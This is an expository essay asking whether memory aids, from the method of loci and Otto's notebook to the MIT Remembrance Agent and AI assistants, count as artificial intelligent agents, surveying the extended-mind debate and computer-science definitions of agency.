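# Is a memory aid an artificial intelligent agent? Where a tool ends and an agent begins

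## The question and the kinds of memory aid

A memory aid is any technique, object, program or implant that helps a person remember. The oldest are rhymes, written notes and mental images. The newest are programs that store what a person has said or written and bring it up later, sometimes before the person asks. Most memory aids are plainly tools, which serve a purpose that a user or maker has set but do not pursue it by themselves. Some of the newer programs look more like agents, which act in pursuit of a goal, and software companies now sell some of them as agents. Which memory aids, if any, are artificial intelligent agents depends on where a tool ends and an agent begins, and philosophers and computer scientists have drawn that line in quite different places.

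Whether a memory aid is an artificial intelligent agent depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether it is artificial, whether it is intelligent, and whether it is an agent. Answering yes to one settles little about the others. A secretary who reminds her employer of a meeting is an intelligent agent but not artificial. A shopping list is artificial but neither intelligent nor an agent. A thermostat is artificial, and several computer scientists count it as an agent, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

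### What "artificial" and "intelligent" add

The word "artificial" can mean that people made a thing, or that the thing is a sham. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, found both meanings in his dictionary, which listed "produced by art rather than by nature" along with synonyms such as "spurious" and "trumped up". He used the word in its neutral sense of man-made. He illustrated the difference with gems. Coloured glass that resembles sapphire is a man-made fake, but a chemist can also make a gem that is chemically indistinguishable from sapphire, and that gem is man-made without being fake.

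People called memory "artificial" in this neutral sense long before they called computers that. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium* (Harry Caplan's translation, 1954), an anonymous Latin handbook for public speakers from the early first century BCE, divides memory into two kinds. People are born with natural memory, and artificial memory is what training and method make of it. According to the handbook, each needs the other, since method strengthens even a good natural memory but does little for someone with no natural ability. Artificial memory in this sense is real memory, because a speaker who has trained it does remember his speech.

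Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria*, a Roman work from about 95 CE on the training of speakers, mentions one Metrodorus, who claimed to have found 360 places for memories in the twelve signs of the zodiac. Quintilian put this down to vanity, because he thought Metrodorus wanted people to credit his memory to technique rather than natural gifts.

So a technique that exists only in someone's head can be artificial, in the sense that it is a product of human skill. But it may not be an artifact. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on artifacts gives a standard definition of them as objects made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. A trained habit of thought has a maker and a purpose, but it is scarcely an object. This matters for purely mental aids but not for most memory aids, because a notebook or an implant is artificial in either sense.

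"Intelligent" is harder to define, and one common usage treats intelligence as a grade of agency. In *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reserves the phrase "intelligent agent" for a system that acts flexibly as well as on its own. By flexibility he means that the system responds in time to changes around it, takes the initiative towards its objectives, and deals with other agents, possibly people, whose aims may differ from its own. He counts the thermostat as an agent, but not an intelligent one. This usage leaves open whether something could be intelligent in another way without being an agent, as people sometimes suppose of a system that only answers questions.

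### Eight test cases

The following aids run roughly from those that do nothing unprompted to those that do a good deal.

1. The word FACE, which music students learn as a cue for the notes in the spaces of the treble clef.
2. The method of loci, in which a person pictures the things to be remembered at points along a familiar route and later retraces the route in imagination.
3. A notebook, which holds what its owner has written until the owner opens it.
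4. An alarm, which sounds at the time its owner has set.
5. A program that schedules reviews. A learner answers questions on flashcards, and the program works out from the right and wrong answers when to show each card again.
6. A program that offers notes unasked. It follows what its user is reading or writing and displays old notes that seem to bear on it.
7. A brain implant. Electrodes stimulate regions on which memory depends, and in some experimental designs a program times the stimulation by the brain activity it records.
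8. An AI assistant that keeps a memory of its user. It stores details from earlier conversations and draws on them in later ones, and some assistants can also send a message or change a calendar.

Autonomy increases along the list, meaning that the systems act more without a person starting, directing or approving each step. The owner of an alarm chooses both the time and the message. With the review program, the learner still supplies the cards, but the program selects the day. The program that offers notes selects both the day and the note. The ranking is rough at the top, because an implant may act many times a minute without the wearer noticing, though always in the same narrow way, while an assistant may do nothing until someone types a question and then carry out a dozen different steps. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in their course slides on agents, also treat autonomy as a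 spectrum, with simple machines at one end and people at the other. They add that it is adjustable, since a system can hand some decisions to a higher authority.

FACE belongs at the bottom because the letters do so little. It is a mnemonic, a cue that a person has learned to link to something else. According to West (2023), in *Mnemonics as signs of memory*, the word works as a mnemonic only if the student knows that the notes are what she wants to remember, knows the mnemonic, and has already linked the two. Someone who has never had a music lesson sees only an ordinary word. A notebook can depend on its reader in the same way. West gives the example of a single name in his planner, which reminds him to buy flowers for his partner on the way home but would mean nothing to a stranger.

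### How the method of loci works

The method of loci, also called the memory palace, is the most elaborate aid on the list that uses no equipment. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025) reduces the ancient instructions to four steps: choosing a space with distinct locations, making a vivid image of each item, attaching each image to a location, and, at recall, going through the space in order and looking at the images.

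Suppose a woman needs to buy milk, candles, stamps, string and lemons. To remember them, she imagines a route through her home that passes the front door, coat hooks, stairs, desk and bath. She pictures milk pouring through the letterbox in the front door and lit candles sticking out of the sleeves of the coats on the hooks. A queen from a postage stamp walks down the stairs, a cat struggles out of a ball of string on the desk, and the bath is full of lemons. In the shop, she imagines the route again from the front door and uses the pictures to recall each item.

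The details follow the advice in the *Rhetorica ad Herennium*. The *Rhetorica* recommends images that are doing something, with crowns, purple cloaks, smears of blood or mud, or comic effects, because people forget what is ordinary and remember what is strange. The places should differ from one another, since a row of identical spaces between columns would be confusing. They should be neither too bright nor too dim, and about thirty feet apart, though a small house doesn't allow that distance. They should also form a series, so that the speaker can begin anywhere and go in either direction. To keep count, the speaker marks every fifth place, for instance with a golden hand, which in this case would go in the bath among the lemons. The images fade unless the person goes over them again, but the places remain and can hold another list the next week.

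The method seems to help. Ondřej pooled the experiments that compared it with plain repetition in adults. He found a large advantage for recalling a list in order straight after learning it, of 0.88 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 1.25). He also rated the evidence as low to very low in quality, mainly because of a high risk of bias, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than it appears.

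The person does all the work, and the Roman author wanted it that way. Greek writers on memory had compiled images for a great many words so that learners wouldn't have to find their own. He objected that even a thousand images would cover very few of the endless number of words, that a likeness one person finds striking may not impress another, and that supplying everything ready-made takes away people's initiative. Much the same objection would apply to a program that chooses its user's reminders.

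### Two everyday senses of "agent"

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about a dozen definitions from researchers and software companies and traced them to two common uses of the word. In the first, an agent is someone who acts or can act. In the second, an agent is someone who acts in place of another person and with that person's permission, as an estate agent does for a seller. They point out that every agent in the second sense is also an agent in the first, but the reverse does not hold, since a burglar, for example, acts without representing anyone.

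Memory aids blur the two uses of "agent". A traveller who asks a friend to wake her at seven has an agent in both senses. If she sets an alarm instead, the clock takes the friend's place, and we naturally say it does the job "for" her, but that alone does not make it her representative. On Franklin and Graesser's reasoning, the clock would first have to act, in whatever sense agency requires. The same applies to a notebook, which can replace its owner's recall without doing anything. An AI assistant that books a dentist's appointment at its user's request is more plausibly a representative, and it also raises the question of what the user permitted, which the idea of acting alone does not.

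### Goal, policy and feedback

Nearly every account of agency uses three further notions, usually introduced with the example of a thermostat. Suppose its owner sets it to 20 degrees Celsius, the temperature that, according to Simon, is artificially maintained where people spend most of their hours.

The goal is the condition the behaviour aims for, here a room at 20 degrees. The policy is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation. Wooldridge writes the thermostat's full policy in two lines: if the room is too cold, heating on; if the temperature is OK, heating off. A policy can be far longer, and a system may learn it instead of receiving it from a programmer, but it still pairs situations with actions.

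Feedback connects the policy to the goal. At 17 degrees the sensor registers "too cold" and the heating comes on. The air warms, the sensor registers the change, and at 20 degrees the heating goes off. If someone has left a door open, the room may never reach 20 degrees, in which case the heating stays on. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper in what became cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called this feedback negative because the gap between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain any output that would overshoot it. Positive feedback adds to the input without correcting it.

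"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) separates machines that merely have a use from machines whose behaviour is itself purposeful. A gun may serve a purpose, but someone can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target behaves purposefully. A clock is designed for a purpose, but the paper does not count it as purposeful because its movement tends towards no final condition. An ordinary alarm clock is much the same, since it rings at seven whether or not the sleeper is still in bed. If a sensor in the mattress kept it ringing until the bed was empty, it would have a goal by the paper's test.

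None of this decides whose goal it is. Neither line of the thermostat's policy mentions 20 degrees. That number enters only as the boundary between "too cold" and "OK", which the owner set. Wooldridge and colleagues call this the thermostat's "delegated goal". The description is fair, but it includes the point in dispute, since some philosophers deny that a goal from outside can make anything an agent.

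Wooldridge's other simple agent is xbiff, a small program that monitors a user's incoming mail and shows by an icon whether there are unread messages. It is a modest memory aid, with a policy about as short as the thermostat's. Unlike heating, which warms a room, changing the icon has no effect on the mail. The messages stay unread unless the user sees the icon and opens them. Most reminders likewise depend on a person to act on them, and that person may ignore them.

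### Reminding and remembering

The distinction between memory and memory aids is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1914), a dialogue from about 370 BCE. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expects the opposite. He calls writing "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" and says that people who trust in written characters, which are no part of themselves, will stop exercising the memory within them.

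Thamus makes two claims. He predicts that writing will weaken people's memory, which could turn out to be false. He also distinguishes a reminder from a memory, and that distinction would hold even if writing improved everyone's memory. Socrates relies on the distinction when he adds that written words are useful only for reminding someone who already knows the subject. He then compares written words to paintings. The words seem to speak with intelligence, but they give the same answer to any question and cannot distinguish a suitable reader from an unsuitable one. Part of that comparison doesn't apply to an AI assistant, because its answers vary with the question, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant is more than a reminder.

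Thamus's argument about writing applies only partly to the method of loci. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium* likens the places to wax tablets and the images to letters, so a speaker who uses them is in effect writing and then reading. But nothing is written outside the head, and the technique requires the same exercise of memory that Thamus thought writers would give up, so his prediction does not apply. His distinction between memory and reminding still does. An imagined bath full of lemons reminds a shopper to buy lemons, but the shopper could picture the bath perfectly and forget what it was for.

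## Memory aids as supports or as parts of the mind

Thamus assumed that writing is no part of the person who relies on it, but some philosophers now think a notebook can be part of its owner's mind in the same sense as her own memory. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the notebook is an agent, because the agent is the person, and the person includes the notebook. Other philosophers think the notebook supports the person's thinking from outside the mind, which makes it a tool in the ordinary sense. Neither side treats the notebook as a separate agent. They disagree about whether it is part of the person who uses it, and this is harder to settle when a memory aid selects which information to give its user.

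### Otto and Inga

According to the extended mind thesis, objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) introduced the thesis in *The extended mind* with the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. According to measurements they cite, a 90-degree rotation takes about a second in the imagination and about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so rotating shapes on the screen replaces some of the rotation they would otherwise do in their imagination.

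Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to accept that this player is thinking when she uses the implant. But the implant does the same computation as the computer. The only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

This reasoning leads to the parity principle. According to the principle, when part of the world does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in someone's head, it is part of that person's thinking. Under this principle, whether a process counts as thinking depends on what it does, regardless of where it happens.

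The best-known application is to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she remembered it, since people have many beliefs they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's stored memory guides hers.

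An obvious reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common response. He answers that we could describe Inga in the same way. She believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody describes her like that, because she normally uses her memory without thinking about it. Clark supposes that Otto uses his notebook with as little thought.

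So a good deal depends on how Otto uses the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers list four features that matter. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last feature is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

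Clark later used only the conditions of reliable access, ease of use and trust. He thinks Otto's notebook meets them, but a book in a home library does not. Nor does a search engine on a phone, because people don't, or shouldn't, automatically believe whatever it finds. Most people's notebooks would also fail. A shopper who leaves half her lists on the kitchen table doesn't have reliable access to them, so they are useful tools rather than parts of her mind.

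### The coupling objection

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when they interact closely, and the joke is about inferring that something is part of a thinker because it is coupled to one. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Somebody could carry a rock everywhere, use it constantly and trust it completely, and it would still not be part of her memory.

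In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply to Adams and Aizawa's essay in the same volume, Clark offers a joke of his own. Why did the nerve cell think there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. This is absurd too, but only because a single cell doesn't think. It gives us no reason to doubt that the cell is part of the monkey's visual thinking. Likewise, the right kind of coupling is supposed to make a pencil or a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, not turn it into a thinker. He adds that the original paper made a claim about easily imagined circumstances and left open how often, if ever, they occur.

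That seems a good answer to the pencil. The rock is slightly different, because it is stipulated to meet the conditions on access and trust. But the parity principle also requires the object to do the job of a memory, and a rock contains nothing for its owner to look up. The conditions were meant for things that store information, and without that restriction they would count far too many things as parts of the mind.

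Adams and Aizawa's second complaint is that defenders of the extended mind never say what makes a process cognitive. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* they blame the whole thesis on this neglect and the confusion about coupling. They think a process is cognitive because of its nature, and they propose two marks of the cognitive. By this standard, an implant would not count as part of the mind just because it was inside the skull.

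Adams and Aizawa's first mark is that thinking must involve some meaning that does not come from convention. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way, and Adams and Aizawa call such meaning derived. People could agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but they could not agree that a certain pattern of firing in Inga's brain means the museum, because they have no way to pick out the pattern.

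Clark doubts that everything in the mind has to have underived meaning. For example, someone working out how two groups overlap may picture intersecting circles, which represent the groups only by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that this is true of circles on paper, but that a mental image of them may get its meaning in some other way, even if nobody would have had the image before someone invented the diagram. Clark's other example is harder to answer. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they later bring up and read. The Martians store information the way Otto does, only inside their heads, and it would be odd to say that they had no memories. Adams and Aizawa also require only that a cognitive process contain some underived meaning, which helps Clark because Otto's recall, taken as a whole, contains plenty once he has read the page.

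The second mark is how the process works. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects. A notebook preserves the middle just as well. Adams and Aizawa think that brains share many such regularities and that brains combined with tools share hardly any, because a tool can be made of anything and work on any principle. Clark accepts that the processes differ, and points out that notebook entries, unlike memories, don't merge and change while they aren't being used. But he thinks something counts as a stored belief because of how it guides reasoning and action when the person needs it, and in that respect he finds Otto and Inga alike.

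Neither side has much further argument to offer here. In a coarse description, Otto and Inga both store an address and act on it, but in a detailed one they do very different things. Clark admits that he doesn't know how to argue further with someone whose intuitions about the right level of description differ from his. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They also allow that extended minds are possible, though they don't believe people have them. Their objection shows that coupling alone is not enough, but not that Otto's notebook lacks whatever else is needed.

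### Scaffolding and distributed cognition

We could accept that notebooks greatly improve people's thinking without counting them as part of the mind. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls such outside support scaffolding. As West reports, Sterelny's *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010) makes the environment as central to human intelligence as the extended mind thesis does. It explains the same achievements without claiming that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, and West thinks it also fits better with evolutionary science.

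In an earlier paper that Clark discusses, Sterelny gave a reason for drawing the line at the body. Other people can reach a notebook, and some of them may want to deceive its owner. The parts of the body, by contrast, have evolved to work together, so the signals between them are reliable and need little checking. Perception is riskier, so a cat crossing a lawn may stop and look hard even when the way seems clear. Otto has to look at his notebook, so its information reaches him through perception, where an animal has good reason to be careful.

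Clark replies that people often aren't careful. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else. He thinks this happens because we rely on the scene to stay the same and so don't store it. Otto relies on his notebook in the same way. If he discovered that somebody was tampering with it and began to double-check the entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Clark therefore uses the danger that Sterelny describes as a test. The fewer defences a person has against an outside source, the more that source resembles the person's own memory.

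An uncomfortable consequence is that two people could have identical notebooks, equally open to tampering, and only the less cautious owner would have an extended mind. Clark seems willing to accept this. He compares an owner who becomes suspicious for no good reason to someone who believes that aliens are putting thoughts into his head, and so treats his own thoughts as if they came from outside.

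Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, drew the boundary differently. His example, in a 2004 paper that West describes, is a space telescope that records information and sends it via satellite to a computer on Earth, which puts it into a form people can read. Giere regards the whole chain as a distributed cognitive system, in which people and instruments share the cognitive work, but he counts only the people as cognitively active agents. On this view, Otto and his notebook would find the museum together, but only Otto would be an agent.

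In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers Keith Butler, who argued that outside objects cannot be part of the mind because the brain always has the final say. Clark replies that, by the same rule, if only the frontal lobes had the final say, the rest of the brain would not be part of the mind. Inga's stored memory of the address makes no decisions either, yet it is surely part of her mind. Clark doesn't discuss Giere, who could accept this reply because he already includes the instruments in the cognitive system and only denies that they are agents. Clark has no need to dispute that. But for Giere the agent is the human being, while for Clark and Chalmers it is the human being together with the notebook.

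### West on tassels and agents

West uses a theory of signs to argue that reminders need only scaffolding. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held that a sign stands for something to somebody. According to West, a mnemonic is a sign that points to a memory by convention, since the letters FACE neither look nor sound like notes on a stave. He compares it to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of data without containing it.

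His main example is the tzitzit, the tassels that observant Jewish men wear on an undergarment. According to a verse in the Book of Numbers, the wearer should look at them and recall God's commandments. Observant men read the passage aloud at least twice a day, so seeing the tassels reminds them of it. As with FACE, the cue works only for someone who has learned the connection.

West argues that the wearer of tzitzit is the ethical actor, because he wanted to remember and willingly formed the link between the sight of the tassels and the verse. The tzitzit are a deliberately difficult case, since the wearer may catch sight of them without looking for them, and so they can seem to act on him. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, West calls the tassels actants, which help bring about a result without being agents, as a knife does in a murder. West adds that believers would recognise another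 agent, the God who commanded them to wear the tassels, but that this doesn't make the tassels agents either.

West thinks the extended mind implies that it does. On his reading, Clark and Chalmers make the environment just as active as the thinker. If the tassels trigger the memory while the wearer sees them passively, then the tassels are the agent, and the wearer might as well be part of the tassels' memory. Everything except, perhaps, people would then have agency. A frying pan could be waiting for someone to cook with it, and a cash machine could be making its customers type in numbers. West also doesn't see where coupling would stop, since it could run from a customer and his bank card to the bank, its shareholders and the national economy.

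When Clark and Chalmers say that all the parts of a coupled system "play an active causal role", they mean "active" in a modest sense. They are contrasting their view with earlier theories by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, on which the content of a thought depends on remote facts, such as which liquid the thinker grew up calling water. Otto's notebook is active because it affects what he does now. If he had written 51st Street in it, he would have walked to 51st Street. An actant or a knife can also have this sort of influence.

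Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of organism and outside resources, and they propose to see "agents themselves as spread into the world". On this view, the notebook makes Otto a larger agent but is not a second agent. Clark says it would be ridiculous to claim that the notebook on its own is any kind of cognitive system. West complains that Clark and Chalmers never commit themselves on which member of a coupled pair is the agent, but they think the agent is the pair, so his frying pan is an objection to a view they don't hold. Their conditions also exclude a bank's shareholders, because hardly anyone consults them before acting or automatically believes what they say.

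West also objects that the parity principle concerns only results. He says a strict functionalist would have to call Inga's and Otto's trips to the museum equivalent even if she arrived in half an hour and he got lost and took forty-five days. This objection also seems wrong, because a notebook that left Otto wandering for weeks would hardly meet the condition that it give him the information without difficulty. Clark also distinguishes functionalism from a concern with outward behaviour alone. He cares about how the stored information enters into a person's reasoning, including reasoning that leads to no action.

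West's account of mnemonics is stronger than his case against the extended mind, and one can accept the first without the second. A defender of the extended mind can agree with West about tassels, FACE and an alarm that only rings, because these are cues to something the person has stored in her own head. The tassels, for example, remind the wearer of the commandments without containing them. Otto's notebook is different because it stores the museum's address. If he had only a string round his finger, he would know that he had meant to do something but not where the museum was.

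West's idea that the actor is whoever formed the link also fits simple aids such as an alarm. It fits less well when a program detects that its user is writing about Lisbon and displays a note she wrote three years ago. She never connected the note with what she is writing today. The program made the connection, using rules that its makers chose or that it learned from data, and West doesn't say who the actor is in such a case.

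### Aids that answer back

People tend to stop noticing a tool once they are used to it. Philosophers call such a tool transparent. Michael Wheeler discusses this in *The Reappearing Tool* (2019), an article on smart technology and the extended mind that West quotes. Martin Heidegger's example was a carpenter who no longer thinks about his tools as he works. Maurice Merleau-Ponty's was a blind person who, with practice, feels the ground through her cane instead of feeling the cane. Wheeler suggests that we might think of the cane as like one of her own sense organs in this respect.

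West isn't persuaded. He looks through his glasses without noticing them, yet he still knows where he ends and they begin. He also objects that nobody asked the carpenter or the blind person what they experience. This is a fair point, because transparency is a claim about someone's experience. Clark also relies on transparency when he assumes that Otto uses his notebook without thinking about it, but Otto is imaginary, so Clark can give him any experience the argument needs.

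A notebook can become transparent partly because it contains only what its owner wrote. A program that selects, rewords or contradicts has many more ways to "reappear", in Wheeler's term. Once a user wonders why an assistant has brought up a particular note, she is thinking about the assistant as well as the note. If she then checks what it tells her, the assistant fails the trust condition and is an outside source. If she doesn't, it may qualify as part of her mind, and its mistakes become her beliefs. Sterelny's worry about interference is also more pressing here than it was for Otto, since the company that runs an assistant can remotely change what it remembers or how it chooses notes.

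In the workshop paper *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), computer scientists in Glasgow, consider which theory of memory aids best suits generative AI. They think it could increasingly meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Phones and smart glasses would keep it within reach, and people could consult it in ordinary speech, though trust would depend on its accuracy. But they see its autonomy as a problem. If the AI does the remembering while the user does nothing, they say, this looks less like extended memory and more like "potentially maladaptive offloading", in which people hand over a mental task in a way that may harm them.

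The difficulty may be real, but autonomy by itself doesn't seem to be the reason. People often remember things without trying, as when the smell of floor polish brings back a school corridor. By the parity principle, then, speaking first doesn't put an aid outside the mind. A better reason for doubt concerns the feature that Clark and Chalmers were unsure about, which is that Otto accepted each fact before he wrote it down. An assistant may save a remark that its user made in passing and never meant to keep, and she may not recognise it as something she believes when the assistant brings it up again.

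Not every assistant is a scaffold either, at least in the sense Wilson and colleagues take from research on learning, where the learner eventually does without the scaffold. An AI that taught its user mnemonics until she could manage alone would qualify, but not one that told her every morning where she had left her keys. Sterelny's broader use of the word covers both, but Wilson and colleagues prefer the narrower one because they fear that a reassuring label could hide a growing dependence.

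Wilson and colleagues also consider transactive memory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for how people in a group share the work of remembering. The members keep track of who knows what, settle who will remember new information, and know whom to ask for it. Richard Heersmink and John Sutton have argued that the web is not a true partner of this kind, because information flows mainly in one direction. Wilson and colleagues think an AI assistant comes closer, because its user can tell it what to remember and discuss this with it, and it can remind her of things without being asked.

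In the groups that Wegner had in mind, a partner in remembering is another person, and therefore an agent. Such a partner may also be part of someone's mind on Clark and Chalmers's view, which allows one person's beliefs to be stored in another if there is enough trust and reliance between them. Their examples include a secretary, and a waiter who knows what a regular customer likes to eat. The waiter is still an agent when the customer relies on his memory. So even if an assistant were as closely bound up with its user's thinking as the notebook is with Otto's, it could still be an agent. The question doesn't arise for the notebook, because nobody supposes that a notebook has goals.

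Wilson and colleagues describe what they present as a possible case of extended memory, but the assistant in it is more like the waiter than the notebook. A man discusses a social occasion with an assistant that recorded it. He describes an awkward conversation as he remembers it, and the assistant gives a different and perhaps more factual version. If he weighs that version against his own, he is treating it as he would another guest's account, and Clark uses other people's opinions as his example of something that fails the trust condition.

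## Agents as programs that sense and act on their own

A waiter can be part of a customer's memory and still be an agent, so we could not tell which memory aids are agents even from a complete theory of what belongs to the mind. Computer scientists test for agency more directly, usually counting a program as an agent if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Some memory aids plainly fit that description, including one that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the Remembrance Agent.

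### Four definitions

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define agents very broadly in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). As Franklin and Graesser report the definition, an agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as a motor or a screen. Franklin and Graesser point out that what qualifies depends almost entirely on how we interpret "environment", "sensing" and "acting". If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, and taking input counts as sensing and giving output as acting, then every program is an agent.

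Russell and Norvig might not mind, because they offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They say we can think of a clock as a mere object or as a simple agent. On this view, we should ask whether describing an alarm as an agent is helpful, and the answer may depend on what we want to know. We could also describe a notebook as sensing ink and acting on its reader's eyes, but that wouldn't help anyone understand notebooks.

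Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, require four properties of an agent. It is autonomous, operating without direct intervention and with some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, so it can communicate with other agents and perhaps with people. It is reactive, perceiving its environment and responding in good time, and proactive, taking the initiative towards its goals. They call this the weak notion of agency, in contrast to a stronger notion that describes agents in mental terms such as belief and desire.

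A thermostat fails even the weak notion, since it communicates with nobody and only responds to the temperature. Yet Wooldridge's textbook chapter counts it as an agent, and requires the last three properties only of intelligent agents. Wooldridge's two definitions therefore classify the thermostat differently, although they don't differ over what it does.

The fourth property on many lists is a goal. Pattie Maes, who led the MIT group that developed the Remembrance Agent, defined autonomous agents in 1995 as computational systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and by doing so achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Franklin and Graesser thought the mention of goals was crucial, but they weren't sure it excluded an ordinary payroll program. They had similar doubts about IBM's definition, which required only "some degree of independence", something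 a payroll program might have if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude a payroll program without excluding simple agents. They define an autonomous agent as "a system situated within and a part of an environment". The system must sense this environment and act on it "over time", in pursuit of "its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it senses later.

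Because the definition refers to an environment, a system is an agent only in some environments. A robot whose only sense is vision, for example, is not an agent in the dark. The system must also sense and act on its own. Franklin and Graesser explain that an agent needs nobody else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output, though they leave this out of the definition itself. "Over time" means that the system keeps going. Once someone starts a software agent, it typically runs until it stops itself.

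For Franklin and Graesser, an agent's goals can count as "its own agenda" whether evolution produced them or another agent designed them in. A thermostat can therefore have an agenda even though its owner chose the temperature. Wooldridge and his colleagues call a goal set this way a delegated goal.

The last clause requires feedback, such as a thermostat gets from the room it heats.

Suppose a payroll program reads employees' hours at the end of each month and prints their payslips. Franklin and Graesser allow that, loosely speaking, it senses and acts. But the payslips wouldn't normally affect the hours it reads the next month, so the program fails the feedback clause. It also fails the requirement to act over time, because it runs once and then, in their words, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again.

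Franklin and Graesser think a spell checker that a writer runs from a menu is typically not an agent, for the same reasons. The feedback clause is less decisive here than they suggest, since the checker's corrections change what it reads the next time it runs. The better reason is that the checker stops after every run. They say a checker that monitored the typing and corrected each mistake at once "might well be an agent". Both checkers do the same task, so we can't tell from the task alone whether a program is an agent.

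A thermostat is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it runs continuously and has the feedback that the payroll program lacks. A bacterium also qualifies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett includes the thermostat too, though for a different reason. Franklin and Graesser admit that the result is strange and regard it as a risk of proposing any definition. Their definition includes a thermostat that can only distinguish "too cold" from "OK" but excludes a payroll program that works out the tax of a thousand people, so agency in their sense has little to do with intelligence.

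### How the Remembrance Agent works

Rhodes and Starner (1996), in *Remembrance Agent*, address a weakness of search programs, which can find a conference deadline only if the user remembers that there is a conference. Their program searches continuously, using whatever its user is reading or writing as the query.

The program has two parts. The front end runs inside Emacs, a text editor that many people also used for email, and collects the most recent text. The user can set how much it collects, so one suggestion might depend on the last 500 words and another on the last ten. The back end compares this text with the user's old email, notes and other documents, which it indexes every night. The front end displays the best matches at the bottom of the screen, one per line, and updates them about every ten seconds. For an email, the line gives the sender, date and subject, and the user can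 open the whole message with a simple key combination or keep typing.

The program compares texts by their shared words. Rhodes (1997), in *The wearable remembrance agent*, describes the method used in a later version, which ran on a wearable computer. The program discards very common words, reduces the others to their stems, and counts how often each one occurs. The counts for the current text form a list of numbers, or vector, and each stored document has its own vector. To compare two vectors, the program multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, which gives the dot product.

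Suppose a woman is writing about a holiday, and her text contains "tram" twice and "Lisbon" and "hill" once each. An old note contains "tram" three times, "Lisbon" once and "hotel" twice. This note scores 2 × 3 for "tram" and 1 × 1 for "Lisbon", for a total of 7. "Hotel" adds nothing because she hasn't used the word. Another note, about a country walk, contains "hill" twice and scores 1 × 2 = 2. The program puts the note about trams first.

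This simple method still produces different results for different people, because the program searches each user's own files. Rhodes and Starner explain that if an AI researcher writes the word "agents", the program will suggest work on autonomous agents, while a chemist who writes the same word will get lists of solvents.

Most of the clauses in Franklin and Graesser's definition are easy to apply. The program's environment is the editor, the stored documents and the person who uses them. It senses the text and acts over time by changing the display. Rhodes and Starner sort programs into three groups: those that run on request, such as spell checkers; those that wait for a trigger, such as calendars that warn of a meeting; and those that run continuously. They put the Remembrance Agent in the third group, along with on-screen clocks. Hardly anyone would call an on-screen clock an agent,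 so running continuously can't be enough to make a program one.

The program's agenda is less obvious. Its designers wanted it to show useful documents, but Rhodes and Maes (2000), in *Just-in-time information retrieval agents*, explain that a program cannot detect usefulness directly, so it uses similarity as a substitute. They tested this substitute by asking nine researchers to rate 112 suggestions that the program had made for the researchers' own papers. The suggestions averaged 3.3 out of 5 for relevance to the paper but 2.7 for usefulness. Whenever researchers rated a suggestion as relevant but not useful, it was because they already knew the work, and in 68 per cent of those cases they had written it.

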